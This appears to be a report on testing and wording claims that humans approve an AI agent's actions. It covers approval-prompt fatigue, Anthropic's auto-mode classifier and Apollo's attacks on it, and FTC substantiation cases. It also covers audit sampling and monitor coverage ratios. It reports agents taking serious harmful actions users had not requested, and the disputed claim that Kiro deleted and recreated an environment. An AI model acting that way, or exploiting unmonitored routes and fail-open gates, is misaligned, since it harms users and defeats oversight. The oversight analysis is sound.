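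The invented vendor's claim is slightly easier to defend than Cigna's because "approves" is a weaker word than "decides". A bookkeeper can approve a payment that software prepared, provided she looks at it. But Drozd was interpreting a promise that a person would exercise judgment, and a vendor that defends its claim by pointing to the button would be making Cigna's argument. The case also depends as much on what the reviewer could see as on how long she spent. If Cigna is right that its coverage policies settle most of these claims, a doctor may need little time to confirm that two codes do not match. She would still need more than a fraction of a second, and she could not judge anything specific to the patient from the codes alone.

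### What people do when software asks permission

Claude Code frequently asks its users for permission, which provides a large sample of how people behave at approval gates. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for its work.

Neither figure measures attention directly. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they noticed a danger. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more when asked once about the whole job than when asked dozens of times about single commands.

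To find out whether users would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester allowed it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, the classifier behind auto mode.

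The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 (89%). The check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that the check had let through.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the automated check and a person had both reviewed the same commands, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, assuming she paid as much attention as the testers did.

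The testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the fall would come from differences between testers if those who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest.

The experiment has other limits. The testers' own code was not at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. A bookkeeper who handles her employer's money might pay more attention, or she might pay less after two years of doing it. Each tester saw only one planted command, so we can't tell from the results whether a few people were vigilant or many were occasionally lucky. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. And the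 company was testing its own product, shortly before making the automated check the default for many customers.

Even if the true figure for people at work were three times 13.6%, humans would still have "approved" more than half of the dangerous commands.

### How standing permissions shrink the claim

The 97% covers only the prompts that users saw, and many users had chosen to see fewer. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an "allow-rule", a standing permission for certain commands. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

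Some of these rules are much broader than they look. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so an agent that may use Python without asking can delete a folder or send a file with a few lines of code. Anthropic treats such rules as practically the same as allowing everything, and its auto mode ignores them.

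Users can also turn off the prompts entirely, and 25% of interactive sessions began with them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point either turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A software firm whose developers work this way can't truthfully tell its clients that a person approves each command, even if every developer has a working approval screen.

The same thing can happen with bill payments. Suppose a customer of the invented vendor makes 4,000 payments in a month. The bookkeeper has ticked "always allow" for regular suppliers, who receive 2,400 of the payments. She releases another 1,000 with an "approve all" button and opens the last 600 one by one. All 4,000 went through the payments module, but she made a separate decision about only 15% of them. That may be a sensible use of her time if the 600 include every new supplier and every large sum.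 The vendor would still need to know that figure of 15% before using the word "every" in a claim about approvals.

### When the automated check is safer

These results support a serious argument for removing people from the approval step. If an automated check stops 89% of dangerous commands and a person stops 14%, a company that insists on human approval is choosing the weaker safeguard and wasting the reviewer's time.

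Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions from customers who had agreed to share data, and an AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

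The check makes mistakes too. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, attacked it with artificial examples built to find its weaknesses. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. After three blocked actions in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

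A result about commands also may not carry over to bills. Anthropic built its classifier to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Every supplier payment goes outside the company, and most are hard to reverse. The bookkeeper has to decide whether the company owes the money, and she may know that the goods arrived broken or that the supplier closed last month. A check without that information can't replace her on those payments, even if it reliably detects suspicious account numbers.

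Replacing the bookkeeper with an automated check would make the claim of human approval false, even if the check reviewed bills far better than she did. The vendor might argue that she approved every payment by approving the check, but that is a standing permission with no limits on suppliers or amounts.

Buyers may also want a person involved for reasons that have little to do with catching errors, and a high catch rate does not meet those needs. An auditor may need somebody who can explain why a payment went out, and a company's rules may require a named employee to release large sums.

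### Why attention wears down

The fall from 17% to 5% within a session fits a broader argument by Mitchell and colleagues that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation", which psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready she is when it fails. The bookkeeper in the invented example used to enter each invoice herself and knew the usual prices. After a year of approving what the assistant prepares, she may no longer notice an odd price.

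Mitchell and colleagues put much of the blame on design. An agent's user has to supervise the software while doing her own job, and it produces more material than she can read. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. This would weaken review further, and training on the resulting approvals would reinforce the pattern.

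Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's studies, including research on coding, essay writing and older kinds of automation. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that users seldom study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no screen can make up for an employer that schedules eight hours of approvals without a break.

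If they are right, a vendor can't test its approvals once at launch and rely on the result, because the same bookkeeper may pass in her first month and fail in her twelfth. Some of their remedies would change the invented product. The screen could require her to enter the amount she expects before it shows the assistant's figure. The customer could rotate the work among several people and keep it away from anyone who gains from a quick approval. The software could also group related payments and show what has changed since last month. This is still bulk approval, but it gives her something to judge, unlike a button that clears 50 unrelated items.

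### A short test protocol

Mitchell and colleagues list approval time, refusals and planted errors among their measures for tracking the quality of oversight. A vendor and a willing customer can run a test in a few weeks using these measures and a count of bulk and standing approvals. Each measure can mislead alone, so the table gives an innocent explanation for a bad result on each.

| Measure | How to take it | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
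|---|---|---|---|
| Approval time | Median time from opening a payment to releasing it, for simple and complicated payments separately | Far shorter than a careful colleague needs, or no longer for complicated payments | She checked the invoices earlier, outside the software |
| Refusal rate | Payments refused or corrected, as a share of those she decided | Close to zero, or falling while errors stay as common as before | The software is nearly always right |
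| Planted errors | Share of false payments she stops, early and late in a session | Low, or much lower late in the session | The screen hides what she would need to see |
| Bulk and standing approvals | Share of payments released in batches or under a saved permission | High among large payments or changed bank details | The batches contain small, identical payments |

Planted errors provide the best evidence, because the tester knows the right answer. They should resemble the mistakes that matter, such as a changed account number, a duplicate invoice, an extra zero or an unknown supplier. The harness must drop a planted payment even if the bookkeeper approves it. She should know that she is being tested, but not when, and the tests should be rare enough that she doesn't start looking for them. If she misses every changed account number because the screen doesn't show account numbers, the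 vendor has to fix the screen before testing her.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A bookkeeper who stops 18 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Even if she stopped all 20, she might be missing as many as one error in seven over the long run. If she stopped all 60 in a larger test, that maximum would fall to about one in twenty. A vendor with many customers can combine their results, as long as it also reports how much the results differ between customers.

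The protocol should also include refusals. The tester rejects a few test payments, leaves others unanswered, and checks with the bank that none of them went out.

There is no accepted standard for how many errors a reviewer has to stop before "approves" is a fair description, so the vendor should choose a threshold and write it down before seeing the results. It should also repeat the test after a few months and whenever the screen or the workload changes.

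Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop working once it becomes a target. If the bookkeeper's bonus depends on spending 20 seconds on each payment, she can open it, wait 20 seconds and approve it without checking it.

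## Gathering the evidence before the claim is made

The invented vendor can find out whether its claim is true by mapping the assistant's routes and testing the bookkeeper's approvals. American advertising law requires an advertiser to have its evidence, which lawyers call substantiation, before it makes an objective claim. A vendor that publishes first and checks later breaks this rule even if the check confirms the claim.

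### The reasonable-basis rule

The rule comes from a dispute over a sunburn treatment. In Pfizer's television advertisements for Un-Burn, a model in a bikini applied the product and said that it "anesthetizes nerves". FTC staff complained that Pfizer had no well-controlled scientific studies to support this. In its 1972 decision, the FTC held that making a claim without a "reasonable basis" is unfair to consumers even if the claim turns out to be true, but it did not insist on such studies. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 article in the Duke Law Journal, the FTC reasoned that the manufacturer should bear the risk that a product doesn't work as advertised, by checking the claim before making it.

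Pfizer had tested the safety of Un-Burn on animals and people. Its evidence of pain relief was weaker, because it came from medical literature and from injecting guinea pigs with benzocaine, one of the ingredients. Yet Pfizer advertised relief to people who rubbed the finished product on their skin. The Duke article points out that Pfizer's conclusions may have been unreasonable "if only the ingredients were analyzed and not the final product combination". Similarly, the approval screen is one component of the invented assistant, and testing it alone leaves the whole assistant untested.

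The article also gives a reason to doubt that Congress meant the FTC to have this power. In the 1930s Senate debate over the FTC's advertising powers, Senator Wheeler, a sponsor of the law, said the agency could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly believed his rayon was the best in the world. The article concludes that Congress expected the legality of an advertisement to depend on whether it was true, not on what the seller had in its files.

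The FTC's 1984 policy statement on substantiation gives a better justification for gathering the evidence first. An objective claim implies that the seller has grounds for it, and buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. A seller without grounds has therefore misled buyers about its evidence, whether or not the claim is true. For example, a finance manager who reads "a human approves every action" will assume that somebody at the vendor has checked.

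If an advertisement promises a particular kind of proof, such as "tests prove" or "studies show", the seller must have at least that proof. If the invented vendor adds "independently audited" to its claim, it needs an independent audit. The FTC also expects sellers to have evidence for any reasonable reading of their words, even ones they did not intend, so evidence about payments alone would not be enough for the invented vendor.

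Evidence gathered after a claim is made has limited value. The FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case, judging the evidence the seller already had, and deciding how broad an order should be. Suppose the invented vendor checked a small sample before launch and a larger one after a complaint. The larger sample could show that the small size of the first did not matter. If the vendor had checked nothing before launch, a perfect result afterwards might persuade the FTC not to sue, but the vendor would still have broken the law.

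### How much evidence is enough

The FTC listed five factors in *Pfizer* for deciding how much evidence a claim needs, and six in 1984. *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation?* (Shaheen, Mudge and Russell, 2011) sets out both lists. They share three factors, so there are eight in all.

| Factor | List | Application to "a human approves every action" |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Both | One exception makes it false, so the vendor needs evidence about every route |
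| Product | Both | The assistant moves money and changes records, which calls for more care than software that only drafts text |
| Consequences of a false claim | Both | Money may go to a thief, and the buyer may have dropped a check that would have stopped it |
| Buyers' reliance | 1972 | High, because buyers cannot see the scheduler or the sync job |
| Type and accessibility of evidence | 1972 | Banks, mail servers and accounting software already keep the records |
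| Benefits of a truthful claim | 1984 | Buyers can compare products and decide which checks to keep |
| Cost of the evidence | 1984 | Far lower than for a clinical trial |
| What experts consider reasonable | 1984 | Unsettled |

Most of these factors favour a demanding standard. The cost is modest and the records exist, so a vendor would struggle to explain why it had not looked at them. But the factors have no fixed weights. The Duke article objected that an advertiser could work through the *Pfizer* list conscientiously and the FTC could still reach the opposite result from the same list.

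The last factor is the most uncertain, because no profession has agreed how to test an oversight claim. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring described the standards of evidence as still developing even for claims about an AI product's accuracy, which are more familiar.

The New York Jewelry Company advertised eyeglasses at a discount price of $7.50 but sold fewer than 10 of about 1,400 pairs at that price. In 1970, an appeals court enforced an FTC order that barred the company from advertising "discount prices" unless it first conducted a statistically significant survey showing that prices in its area were substantially higher. An approval screen's records cannot support a claim about every action, much as the company's own price list could not support a claim about prices across the area.

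FTC orders often require "competent and reliable evidence". This usually means tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. For health claims the FTC adds the word "scientific", and experts accept only a controlled clinical trial for many of these claims.

The standard is flexible enough that the FTC can lose a case under it. The FTC sued Lane Labs, a supplement maker, alleging that it lacked such evidence for its claims that its products strengthened bones and improved male fertility. The FTC's experts objected that the company's studies had too few participants, used rats, and tested products with different inert ingredients. The company had inferred fewer fractures from a study that measured bone density. The trial judge accepted that credible experts could disagree and ruled for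 Lane Labs in 2009, but an appeals court sent the case back in 2010 for a closer look at each claim.

The same objections would apply to weak evidence about oversight. A vendor might sample only 20 effects, run its tests in a demonstration account, or test last year's version. It might also count clicks and infer that someone judged each payment.

### Workado and the borrowed 98%

The FTC's case against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, concerns a claim about all uses of a product that had been tested for only one. Workado sold a detector that highlighted sentences likely to have come from an AI model. Its website advertised 98.3% accuracy and claimed that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

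According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built, trained or tested the underlying model. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado promoted it mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, including text from AI models not used in the training.

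The 98.3% figure was real but came from academic text. The students had also tested their model on other kinds of writing and published the results. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written text from outside academia was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave the accuracy on general text as 53%, and one of its directors compared the product to a coin toss. In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, not its overall accuracy. If that figure and the 74.5% average come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human ones. The average would then hide how much worse the model was at recognising AI-written text. Even 74.5% is far below the advertised 98%.

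The invented vendor would repeat Workado's mistake if it bought an approval screen from another company and cited that company's tests to support a claim about the whole assistant. Even excellent tests of the screen would not cover the scheduler or the sync job.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, dated 21 August 2025, bars the company from claiming that any AI-detection product is effective unless the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it. Workado must have this evidence when it first makes the claim and whenever it repeats the claim.

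The order also requires Workado to keep records of its tests, including the test plan, the data and their source, any statistical analysis, and the reasons the test data suit the product's expected uses. Workado must keep any evidence that contradicts or qualifies a claim, including complaints, for five years after it last makes the claim.

Workado must email its subscribers about the settlement and file a compliance report after one year, then annually for three more years. The order lasts at least 20 years. It requires no payment, but each violation could lead to a civil penalty of up to $53,088, the figure the FTC gave in April 2025.

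Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to also require independent testing. The FTC replied that independent tests can be part of a company's evidence but that the order was sufficient without them. The order binds only Workado and concerns only AI detectors, so it sets no standard for oversight claims. Its list of records is still a good starting point for a vendor deciding what to keep.

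### Why the approval log can't prove "every"

The approval screen's log is the easiest evidence for the invented vendor to produce, but it contains only the actions that reached the screen. If the assistant had also paid 10,000 bills by another route, the log would look the same.

A log of everything the assistant does would be better, but such logs often have gaps. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, quotes a finding by Nian and colleagues that agents' logs often omit or poorly record retries, approvals and errors. Crashes also cause gaps. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a program that sends an instruction to an outside system and fails before it records the result. If the invented assistant failed this way while paying a supplier, the payment could go through without appearing in the log.

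A checker should therefore start with the effects, as the bank, the mail server and the accounting software recorded them, and work back to the approvals. For an agent that runs commands on a computer, operating-system logs like those used by guardscope serve the same purpose. The check has five steps:

1. Export every payment instruction, sent message and record change for the same period.
2. Combine them into one list with one line per effect, and remove the effects that employees caused by hand.
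3. Draw effects from the list at random.
4. For each one, look for an approval by a named person, given before the effect, with the same recipient, account and amount.
5. Count every effect without such an approval as unapproved, then find out which route it took.

The second step is difficult if the assistant shares an account with a person. If the assistant sends reminders from the bookkeeper's address, they look the same in the mail server's log as messages she wrote. The vendor can avoid this by giving the assistant its own login for each outside system.

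The fourth step depends on how much the approval record contains. Solozobov proposes that a record of permission should include the requested action, the decision, the rule applied and the person or body on whose authority the decision was made. For a human approval, the vendor should also store what the screen displayed at the time. Without that, nobody can later tell whether the bookkeeper saw the account number.

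### What a clean sample shows

A small sample is enough to refute the invented vendor's original claim. At the large customer with 10,000 effects a month, only 40% passed an approval gate, so five effects drawn at random would include at least one unapproved effect 99% of the time.

Suppose the vendor then puts gates on the reminders, record changes, retries and refunds. The customer still produces 10,000 effects a month. A checker draws 300 of them at random and finds an approval for every one.

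If a share *p* of all effects is unapproved, the chance that *n* random draws contain none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest share that is reasonably compatible with the clean sample, the checker sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The checker can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the effects were unapproved. If the true share were higher, a sample this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this limit. But with 10,000 effects a month, up to about 100 could still be unapproved, which is too many to support a claim that every effect was approved.

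Such a sample can easily miss a rare route. If an overlooked routine causes 0.5% of the effects, or 50 a month, the chance that 300 draws miss all of them is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the checker needs 598 draws (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995, rounded up).

| Effects sampled, all approved | Upper limit on the unapproved share (95% confidence) | The same limit in effects per month | Chance of missing a route with 0.5% of effects |
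|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | About 300 | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 | 22% |
| 598 | 0.5% | About 50 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 | 0.7% |

These figures are for independent draws. A checker who never draws the same effect twice from a list of 10,000 needs about 580 draws instead of 598.

The checker can do much better by sampling each kind of effect separately. Suppose the overlooked routine only changes supplier records. Its 50 changes make up 2.5% of the month's 2,000 record changes, so about 120 draws from that group give a 95% chance of catching it. The checker can also take more samples from the effects that could do the most damage, such as new bank details.

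The draws must also cover the whole period. If the routine makes all 50 changes on one night and the checker samples from only one randomly chosen day in a 30-day month, the sample will miss them at least 29 times out of 30.

For the invented product, a computer could compare all 10,000 effects with the approval records, which would eliminate sampling error for that month. Sampling would still be useful for questions that need a person's judgment, such as whether the screen displayed enough information or whether one click released 50 unrelated payments. In other products, the approvals may be in emails or chat messages that somebody has to read one at a time, so the checker has to rely on a sample.

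Even a full comparison covers one customer in one month. A public claim about a product with hundreds of customers needs evidence from several of them, with different plans and settings. If the vendor checks only customers who kept the default settings, its evidence doesn't cover those who changed them, just as Workado's academic text didn't cover other kinds of writing.

### Why the vendor still needs the route inventory

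A one-month sample misses any route that was idle that month and any system whose records the checker forgot to export. The route inventory can reveal both before anything goes wrong.

The vendor can also use the inventory to decide what to test. Its engineers can trigger each route in a test account instead of waiting for it to produce an effect. For example, they can enter an overpayment, put one address in the assistant and a different one in the accounting software, or arrange for a bank to reject a payment. They then leave the approval screen untouched and check whether anything goes out.

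The engineers should also test what the approval gate does when something breaks. It fails closed if it holds actions, and fails open if it lets them through. The engineers could disconnect the screen's database, fill its queue or restart the harness while payments are waiting. If any payment goes out, the gate fails open, and the claim is false whenever that fault occurs.

Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next. The log of an advisory review may look flawless, with a reviewer's name and the word "rejected" beside a payment, but only the bank's records would show that the payment had already gone out.

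### A ratio that software can check

Solozobov offers a way to automate part of this work for AI agents. Automated monitors score an agent's steps by how suspicious they look. A developer may report that a monitor watched a test run even if it scored only some of the steps. Solozobov's software reads the record of the run and calculates a coverage ratio, the share of risky steps that the monitor scored. A step counts as scored only if its score appears in the record beside the action. The software blocks the release unless the ratio is 1.

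Solozobov demonstrates the check with a made-up example in which a payments agent takes three risky steps. The record names a monitor, but the monitor scored only one of the steps, a ratio of 0.333, and missed a money transfer and the deletion of a record. A reader who checked only that a monitor was named would not notice the gap.

By default, every step that uses a tool counts as risky, but a team can choose its own list. When Solozobov narrowed the list to the two steps that change something, the ratio fell to zero because the monitor had scored only the step that changed nothing. The usual worry is that a vendor will narrow the denominator to improve its figure, but here narrowing it lowered the figure. A reader therefore needs the list of risky steps as well as the ratio.

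A vendor could adapt the check to human oversight by replacing the monitor's score with a named person's approval, but the same limits would apply. Solozobov stresses that full coverage does not ensure accuracy, because a monitor can score every step and judge them all badly. The check also uses only the agent's record, so the invented scheduler, which makes no tool calls, would not lower the ratio. The examples show how the software works but do not measure how often real products have such gaps.

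Solozobov's companion score measures how complete records are. Two public records of real agent runs, one from coding and one from web research, each scored 0.458 out of 1. The coding record did not identify anyone or anything that had checked the work. The web research record did, but its account of the agent's messages and tool calls was incomplete. A vendor should therefore accompany any overall score with a list of what is missing.

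### The evidence file

The vendor should keep its evidence in one file that someone who did not do the work can follow. The table lists what the file needs, with entries the invented vendor might make after adding its new gates.

| Item | What it records | Invented vendor's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What the claim covers, with a reason for each exclusion | The assistant as sold and its refund rule; customers' own scripts excluded because the vendor does not control them |
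| Route inventory | Every trigger, effect and gate, and the result of setting off each route | Five routes, each tested with approvals refused, with approvals left unanswered and with the screen disconnected |
| Sample | Source of the records, period, method of selection, matching rules and results | 598 of 10,000 effects at one large customer, from bank, mail and accounting records, with similar samples from four smaller customers |
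| Version | Software release, plan, settings and standing permissions at the time | Release 4.2, business plan, no standing permissions |
| Date | When the tests ended and when the claim first appeared | Tests ended on 3 March; claim published on 10 March |
| Exceptions | Unapproved effects, remaining unattended paths, complaints and contrary results | One reminder sent twice after a restart, with the cause and the repair |
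| Owner | The person who answers for the claim and can withdraw it | The head of product, by name |

The file should also include the results of the planted-error tests, because matching an approval to a payment doesn't show that anybody read the invoice.

Vendors are most likely to leave out the exceptions. In the invented entry, the second reminder went out without its own approval, so the claim of "every" was false for that month. The vendor can fix the fault and test again, but it should not delete the original result. Workado advertised a figure of 98.3% from a group of students, although contrary figures from the same students were available to it. The FTC's order now requires Workado to keep such evidence.

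The company's own employees can run the tests, since the FTC asks only that testers be qualified and objective. But it would be unwise to leave the work to the team that built the approval screen, because they know that part best and are the most likely to assume that everything goes through it.

### What a buyer can ask for and test

The FTC requires sellers to hold evidence for their claims but not to publish it, and the agency normally requests it in private, so a buyer who wants to see it has to ask. The most useful thing to ask for is a list of everything the product can do without a person's approval. A vendor can answer quickly if it has traced the routes by which its product can act. If it repeats the claim or describes the approval screen instead, it may not have traced them.

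The buyer can also ask where the vendor's sample came from, how many effects it contained and which version it covered. "We reviewed our approval logs" is a poor answer, no matter how many entries the vendor reviewed. A SOC 2 report can help the buyer find the subcontractors and systems behind the product, though its tests may not cover the approval claim.

A buyer can run some tests without the vendor's help. With a trial account, it can connect the assistant to a spare mailbox, a copy of its supplier records and a bank account with a small balance, and then approve nothing for a week. Any effect the assistant causes during that week has bypassed human approval. To find these effects, the buyer needs only the records from its own bank, mail server and accounting software, not the source code or a statistical formula.

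The trial should give the assistant reasons to act. The buyer can add an invoice with no tax form, a supplier whose address differs between the two systems, and a customer who has paid too much. The original version of the invented product would send the supplier a reminder, and its sync job would overwrite the address. If the buyer had switched on the refund rule, the product would also refund the customer. To test retries, the buyer has to approve one payment to a closed account, then see whether the assistant sends it again without asking.

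After buying the product, a customer can make a rough check by subtracting the number of approvals from the number of payment instructions. If the bank received 5,500 instructions from the assistant in a month and the bookkeeper made 4,000 separate approvals, at least 1,500 instructions had no approval of their own. The customer can then ask the vendor how those instructions reached the bank.

These tests can disprove the claim but can't prove it. A week's trial will miss a year-end routine, and a trial account may have different settings from the product the buyer ends up using. The buyer also can't trigger every fault inside the vendor's system. The buyer can repeat the trial with its own settings before relying on the claim, and keep its second check on suppliers' bank details in the meantime.

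## Wording the claim and keeping it true

After tracing its routes and counting its effects, the invented vendor knows that "a human approves every action" is wrong. At the large customer, the bookkeeper approved 4,000 of the 10,000 effects in a month. The vendor now needs a claim that fits those figures and a way to notice when the claim is no longer accurate.

### What the claim has to settle

A sound oversight claim answers six questions. The original sentence answers some of them wrongly and ignores the rest.

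| Question | "A human approves every action" | What the invented vendor could truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions? | All of them | Paying a bill for the first time |
| Who approves? | "A human" | An employee the customer has chosen |
| Before or after the effect? | Before, by implication | Before |
| Under which settings? | No answer | Business plan, standard settings |
| What runs unattended? | Nothing, by implication | Reminders, record changes, retries and refunds |
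| As of which version and date? | No answer | Release 4.1, checked on 2 February |

The third question is easy to get wrong. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has an optional Supervised mode. According to AWS's *Privacy and security*, the agent in this mode writes its changes to the user's disk as it works, then asks the user to accept or reject them at the end of its turn. Rejecting them restores the old files. For a text file, that is nearly as good as approval beforehand. A payment system that worked this way would send the money before the user reviewed the payment, so a vendor that said users could reject payments would be promising to recover money already sent.

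Some companies already publish most of what a reader needs. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, lists the actions that require approval by default in its coding agent: editing or deleting files, running commands, making web requests and handing work to sub-agents. It also names the read-only tools that always run without approval.

### The invented sentence, written three ways

A headline has the least room, so the vendor has to decide what to leave out. In the FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013), agency staff advise advertisers to build limits into the claim itself where practical, instead of adding a separate disclosure. If an advertisement needs a disclosure and the format has no room for a clear one, they advise against running it there. This is staff guidance, and following it does not protect a company from a case. On that advice, the vendor might write:

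> On the Business plan, you approve each bill before we pay it. Refunds, reminders and supplier updates run automatically.

The first sentence fits the 4,000 payments, and arguably the 900 retries, since each retry pays a bill that the bookkeeper has approved. The second sentence names the other 5,100 effects, but "supplier updates" sounds like a new phone number when it also includes bank details. "Changes to suppliers' bank details run automatically" would be more honest. The FTC has told businesses that the need for a disclosure is often a warning sign about the claim. Here it is also a warning sign about the product, and a vendor unwilling to publish that wording should change the sync job first.

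A product page has room for the settings, the exceptions and a number:

> On the Business plan, with standard settings, an employee you choose approves each bill before our first attempt to pay it. The approval screen shows the supplier, the amount and the due date, but not the account number. Without asking, the assistant emails suppliers about missing documents, updates supplier records each night (including bank details) and resends payments that the bank rejects. If you switch on refunds, it also repays customers who overpay. In January, people at one large customer approved 40% of the payments, messages and record changes that the assistant made. This describes release 4.1, which we last checked on 2 February.

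The vendor would probably prefer to print 72.7%, the coverage for movements of money. It can do that if it labels the figure and prints the 40% beside it. A range from several customers would be better, because both figures come from a single customer, and a customer that needs fewer reminders would show higher coverage without being any safer.

Even a rough figure is better than a general warning such as "some actions may run automatically". The FTC applies similar reasoning to testimonials. The law firm Proskauer explains that an advertiser that shows an unusually happy customer without evidence that the result is typical must disclose what buyers can generally expect, and can't just say "Results not typical".

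A contract schedule, the annex that sets out what a product does, can go through the actions one at a time:

| Action | Approval | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt to pay a bill | Needed before the assistant instructs the bank | A named employee of the customer approves; silence counts as refusal; one approval covers one bill |
| Repeat of a rejected payment | None | Same bill and same amount |
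| Refund | None for the individual refund | Only if the customer's administrator switches on the rule, and only up to its limit |
| Reminder email | None | Sent at set times |
| Change to a supplier record | None | Every night; includes bank details |

Each of the month's 10,000 effects falls into one row, so the schedule covers all of them, though it guarantees approval for only 40%. The schedule should also state the release number and require the vendor to warn the customer before any row changes.

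The schedule can't correct a false headline. FTC staff write that a disclosure "cannot cure a false claim" and that necessary disclosures do not belong in the terms of use. If the home page still has "every action" on it, the vendor has to change the page.

### Accurate and still misleading

Suppose the vendor's lawyer proposes a smaller edit: "Every payment you review is approved by you." The sentence is true, since no payment on the approval screen goes out without the bookkeeper's click. But it would be equally true if the screen had shown her 40 payments and the other 3,960 had gone out without her review, because "you review" limits the claim to payments that reach the screen.

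A hurried reader notices "every payment" and "approved by you" and takes them as a promise about all 5,500 instructions to the bank, although 1,500 of them had no approval of their own. The lawyer's precision would not help much, because the FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression. Naming the payments she doesn't review would fix the claim.

### Narrowing the claim or extending the gate

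The vendor can narrow the claim or make the approvals cover more. Narrowing the claim takes an afternoon, since the vendor only has to rewrite the page and have the sales team stop using the word "every". The vendor gives up an attractive promise, but the customer is no safer, because the sync job still overwrites bank details after the vendor admits it.

The vendor could keep its claim by extending the gate to everything, but at 30 seconds each, approving the 6,000 unattended effects would take the bookkeeper 50 hours a month. The extra prompts would also probably tire her, as they seem to have tired Anthropic's testers. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) similarly writes that reviewing every Claude Code command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise adopters, people who use its automated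 check complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Anthropic sells the product, and the busiest programmers may be the ones who chose the automated check, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how much approvals slow people down.

The vendor doesn't have to treat all 6,000 alike. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 record changes involve bank details. Gating those and the 900 retries would take the bookkeeper a little over eight hours a month. Coverage would rise only from 40% to 50%, but no changed account number or second payment of the same bill could go through without her review. The vendor could also remove a route. If the sync job stopped copying bank details, the customer's staff would have to enter them by hand, and the job would need no gate for them.

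With the new gates, the headline could become: "You approve every bill, every repeat payment and every change to a supplier's bank details. Refunds, reminders and other record updates run automatically." Half of the effects are still unattended, but this is a better product and a better claim than the first rewrite because the approvals now cover the events that a finance manager worries about.

### "By default": Amazon and Kiro

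Vendors often qualify an oversight claim with the words "by default", and a public dispute over Kiro shows how little that can settle.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system went down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let the Kiro agent make changes. A Reuters story in The Standard repeats the Financial Times's account that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

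Amazon disputes this. In its published response, it attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event was extremely limited and affected one service, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It also says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that the newspaper's report of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false.

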